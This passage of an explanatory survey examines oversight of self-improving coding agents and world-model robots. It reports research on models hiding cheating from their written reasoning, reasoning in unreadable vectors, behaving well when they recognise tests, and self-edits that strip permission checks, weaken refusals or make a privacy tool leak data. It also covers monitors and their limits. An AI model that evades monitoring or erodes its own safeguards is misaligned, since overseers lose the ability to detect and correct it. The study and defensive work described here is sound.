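One plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so a long passage about it would incur a large penalty. The model can earn the same reward with a smaller penalty by keeping its usual reasoning and changing only the final code. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute followed up this result but call their experiments preliminary. Removing the penalty isn't clearly better, because the models trained without it showed more misalignment in other tests.

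Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability, though Google released the model before the benchmark existed. A high score makes reasoning that shows no sign of bad intent weaker evidence of good behaviour, but it isn't evidence of deception.

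### Reasoning without text

Developers could also build models that need to write less. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved OpenAI's Astra model but made it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, names the technique as recurrent depth. In general, a model with recurrent depth passes information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text.

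Suppose a problem takes 1,000 sequential computational steps, and a model can do 100 before it has to write something. It then needs to write at least nine intermediate notes. If the model can go through its layers ten times before writing, it can solve the problem without notes, and the intermediate results exist only as vectors.

Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

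A coding agent's readable reasoning is therefore a feature of how developers currently build language models, and they could give it up for better performance. If an agent did most of its planning in vectors, its code edits would be as readable as before, but the agent would otherwise resemble the warehouse arm's world model, with the added difficulty that nobody wrote its cost function.

### What each reviewer could check

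Suppose one reviewer has to approve the warehouse arm's next plan and another has to approve the repair agent's patch for the plus-sign bug.

| Question | Robot arm | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is it aiming for? | The goal photograph and the cost formula | The request is readable, but the model's own motives aren't |
| What will it do? | A list of 25 movements | The text of a patch |
| What does it predict will happen? | Readable only through a decoder | Partly readable in its written reasoning |
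| What will really happen? | Mostly unknown until the arm moves | Often testable in a sandbox |

The arm's reviewer can recompute the score of every imagined future and confirm that the planner followed its rules. The reviewer can also detect some dangers without decoding anything. Each movement is a small change in the gripper's position, so adding up the movements gives the gripper's path, and ordinary software can check whether that path enters an area reserved for workers. This check works no matter how badly the world model predicts.

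It doesn't show what will happen to the things the gripper touches. To judge whether a box will slip or a stack will fall, the reviewer has to trust the world model, use a separate simulator, or let the arm try. A second camera could find a hand that the first one can't see, but it can't show where the hand will be when the arm gets there.

The repair agent's reviewer has less information about the agent's aim but can learn more about the result by running the patch. Testing it on an email address with a plus sign shows whether it fixes the reported bug, and testing it on a string that clearly isn't an address shows whether the agent simply deleted the check. The reviewer can reject a patch that fails either test without knowing whether the agent was lazy, confused or trying to please its grader.

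That advantage shrinks when the agent edits itself. The reviewer can test a new file editor much like any other software, but a new instruction in the agent's prompt affects every later task, including ones nobody has thought of, so the reviewer can only try a sample. If the agent behaves well on the sample because it recognises a test, the reviewer can't tell from the diff or the results, and might not be able to tell from the agent's written reasoning.

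## Do safeguards survive when the system changes itself?

A reviewer can test today's version of a self-improving agent, but that version will write the next one. A safeguard that works now may disappear several edits later, even if nobody meant to remove it. The strictest way to prevent this would be to allow each change only after proving that it preserves the safeguard.

### Proving that a rewrite will help

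Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites its own code when it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, the initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and a utility function, which is the machine's formal goal. The code also contains a proof searcher, which systematically tries out ways of proving things.

A rewrite only counts as useful if the machine can prove that

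$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$

where $u$ is the expected utility. This rules out a quick improvement when waiting for a better one would be worth more, which is why Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal.

The guarantee covers only the goal that the user supplied. If a repair agent of this kind earned utility for each bug report it closed, it might prove that deleting the check on email addresses was its best option. The agent can also rewrite any part of its code, and Schmidhuber notes in his overview *2006* (2007) that even destroying the proof searcher can be optimal. A safeguard in the code therefore survives only if the utility function makes it worth keeping.

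### Why an agent can't prove that its equal is trustworthy

A rewrite poses a deeper problem when it replaces the part of the agent that will judge later actions and rewrites than when it replaces a tool such as a file editor. Proving that a new file editor works may be difficult, but it isn't paradoxical.

Suppose the repair agent acts only after proving, in a formal system $S$, that the action is safe. It is about to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because they aren't known in advance, so it needs a general principle that any action $S$ proves safe really is safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to form this kind of trust the *Löbian obstacle*.

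The name comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$S$ proves $\varphi$". The agent needs to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ that its successor might rely on. Löb's theorem is:

$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi$

$S$ can prove "if $S$ proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If $S$ could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

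The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose $S$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and add the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system proves that $S$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. Since the enlarged system is inconsistent exactly when $S$ proves $\varphi$, it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must therefore be inconsistent, so $S$ proves $\varphi$.

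More intelligence wouldn't remove this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying agent can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, if its own system is strong enough to prove the weaker one sound. But then each successor has a weaker system than the last. With ten systems, each able to prove the next one sound, the agent reaches the weakest after nine handovers and can't make another.

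Everitt and colleagues worked out when an agent would judge a self-modification by its current goal, but even an agent that wants to preserve its goal needs some way to verify its successor.

### What later work achieved

One approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

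Another approach is to give up certainty. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it, along with the rest of its design, isn't motivated to change it. The paper's agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the response an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

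Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

In Demski and colleagues' best theorem, the agent makes each decision separately. It doesn't know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the same rule, and it still finds no self-modification better than leaving itself unchanged. The theorem relies on some strong assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one observation and can't force further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate how good a future choice will be before it knows the choice, which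 Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move.

Tiling theorems reportedly have a long way to go before they can be of significant help in practice. Even a perfected theorem would preserve a badly stated goal just as well as a good one.

### A permission that goes out of date

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems evaluate edits to their own code with tests instead of proofs. Passing a test shows only that a version behaved well in the cases and conditions tested, and it shows even less if the answers leaked into the model's training data. Later versions inherit the edit, along with any assumptions that held during the test but may not hold later.

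*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such an assumption fails. A language model repeatedly edited a small program that had to get permission before acting. The tasks were of four kinds: reading data within a login session, writing files inside an allowed folder, using tools with an approval token, and acting with a simulated user's consent. The researchers usually told the model to make the program more efficient while obeying all the permission rules.

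Each test was a stream of requests mixed with events such as a revoked permission. The environment kept its own record of every action, so unauthorised actions showed up even if the program didn't report them. A program that refused everything would also fail, because a fully correct program had to complete all the permitted work.

Permission checks are an obvious target for optimization because they take a lot of work. In the experiments on changing rules, a full check took 12 units of work, while looking up a permission token's version number took one, as did the action itself. For ten requests in a row, a program that runs the full check every time needs 130 units. A program that stores the answer and checks again only when the version number changes needs about 32. Under the original rules, this shortcut was safe, and optimized programs passed every test.

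Then the service introduced delegated permission, which let one person's permission depend on a grant made to somebody else. Revoking the original grant cancelled the permission but left the local version number unchanged, so the optimized program kept acting on its stored answer. The original program, which the researchers call the *founder*, stayed correct because it checked on every request. In a second variation, a resource's security classification could change without changing the token.

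The researchers ran 72 separate editing histories and made one of these changes in each after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All 72 original programs still worked.

### A correct program left in the archive

The model quickly fixed unsafe programs when it kept editing the current program using the new tests. But unsafe programs persisted when the system chose programs from an archive based on their old scores.

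Zhang and colleagues tested whether existing search software would have this problem by running 48 more histories with components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. The rules changed after eight edits. In 22 histories, selection by stored scores was still choosing the same unsafe program after 100 edits, although the archive in each of those histories contained a correct alternative. The unsafe program had a good score from before the change, and the procedure didn't require it to be retested.

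The remedy is *score refresh*, in which the system reruns the current tests on the archived programs, updates their scores and the feedback for the editing model, and then resumes the search. The researchers refreshed the scores after 20 edits and compared both methods after 60. They also used separate tests, never shown to the editing model, that combined events in new ways.

| Scores used for selection | Unsafe, current tests | Fully correct, current tests | Unsafe, new combinations | Fully correct, new combinations |
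|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In one recorded case, the refresh replaced the unsafe program with an archived one before the model wrote any new code. Refreshed scores are only as reliable as the current tests, as the three unsafe programs in the last comparison show.

Safety also depends on which programs the system retests. In the 72 histories described earlier, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs running. When the system instead retested only the programs chosen to run, none of the running programs were unsafe according to the current tests, even though some edits still started from unsafe code.

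This experiment isolates the effect of the selection rule well, because both rules chose from the same archive. It doesn't show that the Darwin Gödel Machine's own coding agents behave this way, since the researchers supplied the permission tasks and the step that chose which program to run. They also gave every version of the system the new rules and tests as soon as the change happened. In practice, somebody would first have to notice that a permission now depended on something new.

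### What runs when every version fails?

A failed program can stay in use even if the permission rules never change. Let $A_g$ be the set of programs that pass the tests in round $g$, drawn from the current program and two proposed edits. A common rule for choosing the next program $w_g$ is:

$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if any pass} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none pass} \end{cases}$

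The second line is less cautious than it sounds, because the system rejects unproven edits but keeps a current program that has also just failed. Zhang and colleagues started GPT and Sonnet from 42 failed programs each, and in 14 cases the current program and both proposals failed. The rule kept an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while switching back to the founder made all 14 safe.

A weak editing model prolongs the problem. In a follow-up with 198 histories, this rule left unsafe code running in 346 rounds, and Qwen was the editor in 345 of them. The starting point for repairs also mattered. Of 42 failed programs written by three weaker models, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed program, compared with one when each round started from the founder. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of them from either starting point.

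Returning to an old version can be unsafe. From each of 72 histories, the researchers took the latest program that had passed the complete old test suite. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other errors. The researchers therefore recommend *validated rollback*, in which the system looks for an earlier version that passes the current tests and pauses if there isn't one. In another test, a new requirement made every stored program wrong, including the founder. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions until the model produced a repair, which took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

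These safeguards still left room for improvement. The main experiment followed 288 histories for 12 rounds under fixed permission rules.

| Procedure | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, full tests from round 4 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder, full tests from round 4 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
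| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

The extra savings in the top row came partly from programs that skipped necessary checks. Safe optimization therefore kept most of the apparent gain, at least for these small programs with correct starting versions and reliable tests. Where the permission rules changed, savings were still 36.4% when programs were retested before running.

The savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, validated rollback cut the total cost, including testing, by about 35%.

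### Changes in memory, tools and workflow

The permission programs had exact rules and a simple measure of failure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for broader changes by giving agents safety tests before and after they improved themselves. In two of the experiments, the tests were requests for harmful code, and the language model's weights never changed.

| What evolved | Requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
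|---|---|---|
| Memory, before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory, after | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, after | 5.6% | 83.1% |

The agent in the memory experiment had spent three rounds working on SWE-bench and writing down strategies. Although these strategies were about fixing software, the agent refused far fewer harmful requests with them in its context. In the workflow experiment, a search procedure produced a workflow that generated three answers and chose the best. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

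The memory result is a before-and-after comparison, so it measures the total drop in refusals but doesn't show which strategies mattered, or how much of the drop came simply from filling the context with text about coding. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%, so over-reliance on memory probably explains part of the drop.

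Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulation of a customer service agent, safety was stable for 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. When agents trained their own weights, safety fell more gradually. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe-response rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

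In their test of tools, eight language models each built a tool for a harmless task and were then given a related task with a hidden security risk, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe. The test included no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code each time, so it doesn't show that evolution made the agents less safe.

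### Comparing an agent with a copy that didn't change

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests how self-modification affects the safety of personal assistants. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks in a simulated workspace of emails, calendars, health records and other files. During the early tasks, the agent can change its instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not the model's weights. The researchers then switch off further changes and give safety tests to this agent and to a copy that never changed.

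In the main results, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged agents failed none. The researchers had searched for tasks on which the evolved agent would fail and the unchanged one would stay safe, revising each task up to five times. The result therefore shows that a search can find such failures, but it doesn't estimate how often they would happen in ordinary use.

The full set of candidate tasks generated during the search is a better guide. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Both failed on 591 candidates, only the evolved agent failed on 514, and only the unchanged agent failed on 242. Evolution therefore made agents safer on some tasks but less safe on a larger number. The eight-point difference still comes from tasks that the search was steering towards failure.

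Among the trajectories found by search, changes to tools led to failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One agent rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only when asked. This kind of edit is hard to catch later because the agent can leak the details while using the tool for a good reason. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning prevented about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools.

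The paired copies make this stronger causal evidence than a plain before-and-after test. Das and colleagues attribute the failures only to self-evolution as a whole. To attribute them to one tool or memory, they would need a copy of the evolved agent that differed only in that item.

### World models that keep learning

In most of the examples so far, the warehouse arm does not change after training. A real warehouse changes, so its engineers might retrain the world model every night on the day's recordings. The arm's past actions, including its mistakes, would then become part of its training data.

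Retraining can break a guardrail by changing the latent states the guardrail measures. It can also make an alarm's threshold unsafe by improving the model's predictions. Suppose an alarm sounds when the gap between a predicted and a real camera frame exceeds 0.10, and retraining lowers the usual gap from 0.05 to 0.02. A slipping box that used to produce a gap of 0.12 might now produce one of 0.08, which would not trigger the alarm.

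The model can also forget rare hazards. Say the engineers keep 100,000 recordings, of which 50 show a hand near the gripper, and each night they replace the oldest 10,000 with new ones. After ten nights, all the original recordings are gone. If workers have learned to keep away from the arm, the new recordings may contain no hands. The average prediction error would hardly reveal the loss, since hands appeared in only 0.05% of the original recordings.

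A safeguard can corrupt the training data even when it works. Wang and colleagues describe a system whose safety mechanism replaces the proposed action with another. For example, the planner commands a robot arm to reach forward, but a safety sensor detects a person's hand and stops the arm. If the log pairs the planned reach with the harmless result, the model learns that reaching towards a hand is safe. The log should record the action that the arm carried out.

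The one legitimate reason to use the planned action is to model the arm and its safety mechanism as a single system. That model's predictions will hold only as long as the safety mechanism keeps working the same way. If engineers later replace the sensor, the model could predict that the arm will stop when it won't.

Before putting a retrained model to work, engineers could compare its decisions with those of the old one. Wang and colleagues' test for decision-critical errors, the ones that change a safety-relevant comparison between plans, can be written as:

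$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_{\text{old}} \neq F_{\text{new}} \\ 0 & \text{if } F_{\text{old}} = F_{\text{new}} \end{cases}$

Here $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the old and new models' outputs for the same candidate plans, such as which plan is ranked safest. If retraining has changed the encoder, the same latent vector may no longer describe the same scene, so engineers should start both models from the same recorded history. A result of 1 identifies a case that somebody should examine, but it doesn't show which model is right.

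Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, conclude that there is only limited evidence that repeated updates preserve safety in operation. The survey cites several studies of world models that keep learning, which measure forgetting, transfer between tasks and the retention of earlier skills, but they score the results by task performance. A robot arm could stack boxes as well as before even if its world model had lost the ability to predict an injury, so these scores could miss the loss. The survey also cites a simulation in which correct labelling of safety interventions affected how well a policy learned its task, but that experiment didn't retrain a world model.

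Researchers could test whether world-model updates weaken safeguards with an experiment like Zhang and colleagues'. They would retrain a planner's world model many times, rerun the same hazard tests after each update, and count how often the planner fails a test it previously passed. For now, the concern about world-model updates rests mostly on plausible mechanisms, whereas researchers have seen self-improving agents lose safeguards in controlled experiments.

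### What the next version inherits

| | Repair agent | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited by the next version | Code, prompts, tools, memory files and stored scores | Weights, recordings and anything tuned to the old latent states |
| Smallest change that is easy to undo | Often a single edit | Usually a whole training run |
| Parts to restore together | The scaffold and its memory | Encoder, predictor, guardrails, alarm thresholds and any policy trained in the model |
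| Testing an old version | Rerun the current tests in a sandbox | Replay recordings, then try it on the real arm |

The repair agent is easier to roll back as long as it edits only its scaffold. If a new tool leaks private details, a reviewer can find and remove that edit while keeping unrelated improvements, although later tools may depend on the one removed. An agent that trains its own weights loses most of this advantage, because each lesson is spread across millions of weights and can't be removed by deleting a line of code.

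The arm's old model weights are just as easy to store, but they may be harder to reuse. If the warehouse has a new floor or heavier boxes, a model that was safe last month may mispredict how things move. The engineers also need a safe way to stop the arm while they look for a version that works. A permission program can decline to act in the meantime, but freezing the arm is dangerous if it is holding a heavy box above somebody's head.

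Zhang and colleagues' founders survived the change in the rules because they asked the permission service before every action instead of relying on a stored answer. The arm's rough equivalent is the software that checks its planned path against the area reserved for workers. Retraining the world model doesn't affect that check, but the check would need an update if somebody moved the area.

Rollback also has to cover the data the next version will learn from. If engineers restore the arm's old weights but leave the mislabelled recordings in storage, the next night's training can reintroduce the same mistake. The customer service agent would have a similar problem if its developers restored its code but kept its stored conclusion that refunds earn high ratings.

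## Can human oversight keep pace with either system?

Rolling back a bad version helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. How much time people have depends on what they are trying to oversee. The *action clock* is the time a system takes to choose its next action, the *task clock* is the time it takes to finish a job, and the *version clock* is the time it takes to produce a more capable successor.

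| Clock | World-model-centric systems | Self-improving coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 16 seconds on V-JEPA 2's real arms, less with smaller models | Usually one call to a language model |
| Task | Depends on how fast the machine can safely move | Depends on computing speed and how long the tests take |
| Version | A few hours of training for LeWorldModel, plus the time to record new data | About one accepted rewrite a day in AIDE² |

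The AIDE² figure is an average, and the system tried about a dozen rewrites a day to reach it. One engineer could read that many, so people can still keep up with new versions in experiments like this, at least if reading the changes is enough. A planner already acts too fast for people to keep up.

### Thousands of futures, one plan

The warehouse arm's planner simulates up to 3,000 futures for each plan (300 action sequences in each of ten rounds), and the block-pushing planner up to 9,000. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), which tests this kind of planner on scenes made of three-dimensional points, uses 30 rounds for every task and allows two plans per attempt, for up to 18,000 futures per attempt. At one second per future, a reviewer would need 50 minutes to check one of the arm's plans and two and a half hours to check a block-pushing plan.

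Frequent replanning makes it harder for human oversight to keep pace. In *Two Actions from One State* (2026), the system carries out only the first fifth of each plan before planning again. This limits the damage from prediction errors, but 25 movements take five planning calls instead of one.

Nobody has to review the futures that the planner rejects, because the arm carries out only the selected plan. But an arm that carries out one plan a second will carry out 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, about three of those will be, and a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Random sampling works well for finding common faults, but rare ones call for an automatic check on every plan.

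The robot arms in the V-JEPA 2 experiments were slow enough for a person to check each movement, but that probably won't last. Maes and colleagues report that their small model plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. A similar speedup would cut V-JEPA 2's planning time from 16 seconds to a third of a second.

### Checks that run before the arm moves

A *shield* is a program that blocks or replaces any proposed action that could lead to a forbidden state. The software that compares the arm's path with an area reserved for workers is a simple shield. A better one would also account for stopping distance:

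$d = v\tau + \dfrac{v^2}{2a}$

Here $v$ is the arm's speed, $\tau$ is the delay before the brakes engage, and $a$ is the deceleration. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the arm stops within 20 centimetres. If it has to wait a second for a supervisor to press a button, it travels 1.1 metres. Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger in a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path through it and then has too little time to stop.

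A shield can be much simpler than the planner because it doesn't need to know how to stack boxes, but it does need to know where people are and how the arm responds to commands. Related methods include neural certificates, which are learned functions that help prove a controller can't leave a safe region. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that shields and related methods rest on strong assumptions. Some require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, while others require complete knowledge of how the environment behaves or become impractical in large environments.

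Another option is to build the safety limit into the search. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, combined a Dreamer-type world model with a constrained version of the cross-entropy method. Some of the planner's candidate action sequences come from a policy trained to earn rewards, and it samples the rest in the usual way. The world model predicts the reward and the safety cost of each sequence, and the planner scales the predicted cost up to the length of a whole episode:

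$\hat{C} = \dfrac{L}{H} \displaystyle\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t$

In this formula, $c_t$ is the predicted safety cost at step $t$, $H$ is the length of the plan and $L$ is the length of the episode. If enough sequences have a $\hat{C}$ below a fixed limit $b$, the planner ranks only those by reward. If too few do, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost and favours those with the lowest. After the last round, it carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.

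For example, suppose a 15-step plan is part of a 1,000-step episode with a cost limit of 2. If the plan's total predicted cost is 0.015, that scales up to 1 over the episode, so the plan passes. A cost of 0.06 scales up to 4, so the plan fails regardless of its predicted reward. This prevents a lower task cost from offsetting the guardrail cost of brushing past a worker, which could happen if the two costs were simply added.

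Huang and colleagues report nearly zero safety cost on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments, including tasks where the agent had only camera images. That is a good result for a learned safety check, but even a small remaining safety cost would matter in a warehouse. The check relies on a learned estimate of that cost, so the planner can exploit errors in the estimate. When the system finds too few safe plans, it also chooses the least dangerous option instead of stopping.

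Another gap is that nothing tests the final action itself, which comes from a distribution fitted to plans that passed the cost check. If half the safe plans go left around a worker and half go right, their average goes straight through the worker. Later rounds should usually correct this, because plans near that average would fail the check. A separate shield on the final action would be sensible.

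One variant of SafeDreamer also subtracts a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward. It adjusts the multiple according to the costs the agent incurs, which is fine in a simulator but means a warehouse arm would learn partly from accidents. Another variant doesn't plan at each step, because planning takes too long, and instead trains a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts. The policy acts faster, but the system no longer compares the predicted costs of several plans before it moves.

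### Verifying a plan against a written rule

Delgrange proposes a more ambitious check, in which engineers write down what the agent must do in formal logic and a program called a verifier tests the agent's behaviour against it. For a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse, the rule might be:

$F(\text{delivered}) \land G(\neg\,\text{collision})$

$F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "always", so the robot must eventually deliver the package and must never collide with anything. The verifier checks the behaviour that the world model allows, and can then certify the result or return a counterexample, such as a sequence of moves that ends in a collision.

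A verifier would let people work at a manageable speed. They could spend an afternoon debating one line of logic, and the verifier would then apply it to every plan.

However, the proof would be about the world model, which may be wrong about the warehouse. In Delgrange's example, the robot learns mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data don't include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier has to detect that the model lacks data about this route and withhold certification.

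*Safe policy improvement* offers one way to do that. The system keeps every world model that fits its data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. If the data included no recordings of the shortcut, some of those models would presumably contain forklifts. But current versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a complete system.

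It also suggests that a language model could write new specifications when the environment changes, with the verifier's approval as the reward. A model trained on that reward might learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy, so a person should still read them.

### Does the physical world slow the arm down?

A robot has to wait for boxes to fall and its own motors to turn, so it can't run a thousand trials in a minute, as a program in a data centre might. This gives people more time to notice a bad trend, though a company can reduce that advantage by running many robots at once. V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on under 62 hours of robot footage, which 62 arms could record in an hour.

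Training in imagination removes much more of the limit. If engineers train a policy overnight inside a world model that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, the policy gets 8,000 hours of practice in eight hours, or about eleven months of nonstop work. Nobody has watched any of this practice, and none of it has involved a real box.

Imagined practice can't supply facts missing from the recordings. If the warehouse lays a slippery new floor, the arm has to push some real boxes across it before the world model can learn how they slide. Testing also has to happen in the real world. Ha and Schmidhuber, for example, had to run their *Doom* agent in the real game to find out which imagined version of the game had been useful for training.

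Those tests can take much longer than the training. If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$n \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$

To be 95% confident that a robot arm causes a serious failure less than once in 10,000 tasks, engineers need about 30,000 tasks in a row without one. At one task a minute, one arm would take almost 21 days. If training produced a new policy every night, about twenty more would be waiting by the time the engineers had approved the first. They could use 21 arms and finish in a day, or train less often, but either choice costs money.

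### Who reads the code?

Software developers already face a version of this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double output with AI. They counted *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a codebase. The company reached its goal after ten months.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
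| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Applying the percentages to the average developer's output shows that changes with a written comment rose only from about eight a month to nine, while changes that no other person reviewed rose from about two a month to fourteen.

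Reviewers commented on roughly as many changes as before, while many of the additional changes got either an approval without comment or no human review at all. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. The problem was the volume of code, since among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and attracted slightly more comments.

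The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. A revert also requires someone to notice the problem, which is less likely when fewer people have read the code.

The exact effect of AI is also uncertain. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own adoption and use of the tools, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with no limit on its spending on AI tools. Still, the volume of extra code matters more for oversight than its cause.

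Open-source projects show some of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it depended more on who submitted the code than on whether they used AI.

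The rate was much lower for people who run fleets of agents, at under 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so the agents can't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, though one might expect the opposite.

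These studies cover ordinary software, where a mistake usually stays in one product. A self-improving agent's edits to itself can affect everything it writes afterwards, so they deserve closer review. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 rounds of edits in about two weeks, roughly six a day, and a person could have read each round's edits before the next began. A laboratory running a hundred such searches in parallel would produce nearly 600 rounds a day.

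### How much faster is AI research getting?

How often new versions appear depends on how much AI speeds up AI development, and the companies' own evidence on this is mixed. According to Scientific American, Anthropic says that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code it merges, up from low single digits before early 2025, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. If those engineers spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get about an eighth as much review time.

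Having AI write more code doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

That figure is only partly reassuring. Steering could mean hours of careful design or one sentence typed into a prompt, and neither guarantees that anyone understood the finished code. About one change in eight also had no human contribution.

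A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the same laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. The situation may have changed in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing particular releases rather than the overall trend. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, but it describes an earlier period, and a few months can matter in this field.

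### Monitors that work at machine speed

If people can't read everything, developers can use other programs to screen it first. OpenAI's monitoring system scans the reasoning that models write before they act, and classifiers check the models' internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

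The automated investigator is useful because checking every alarm by hand would take too many people. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 daily false alarms would take about 21 people working full time.

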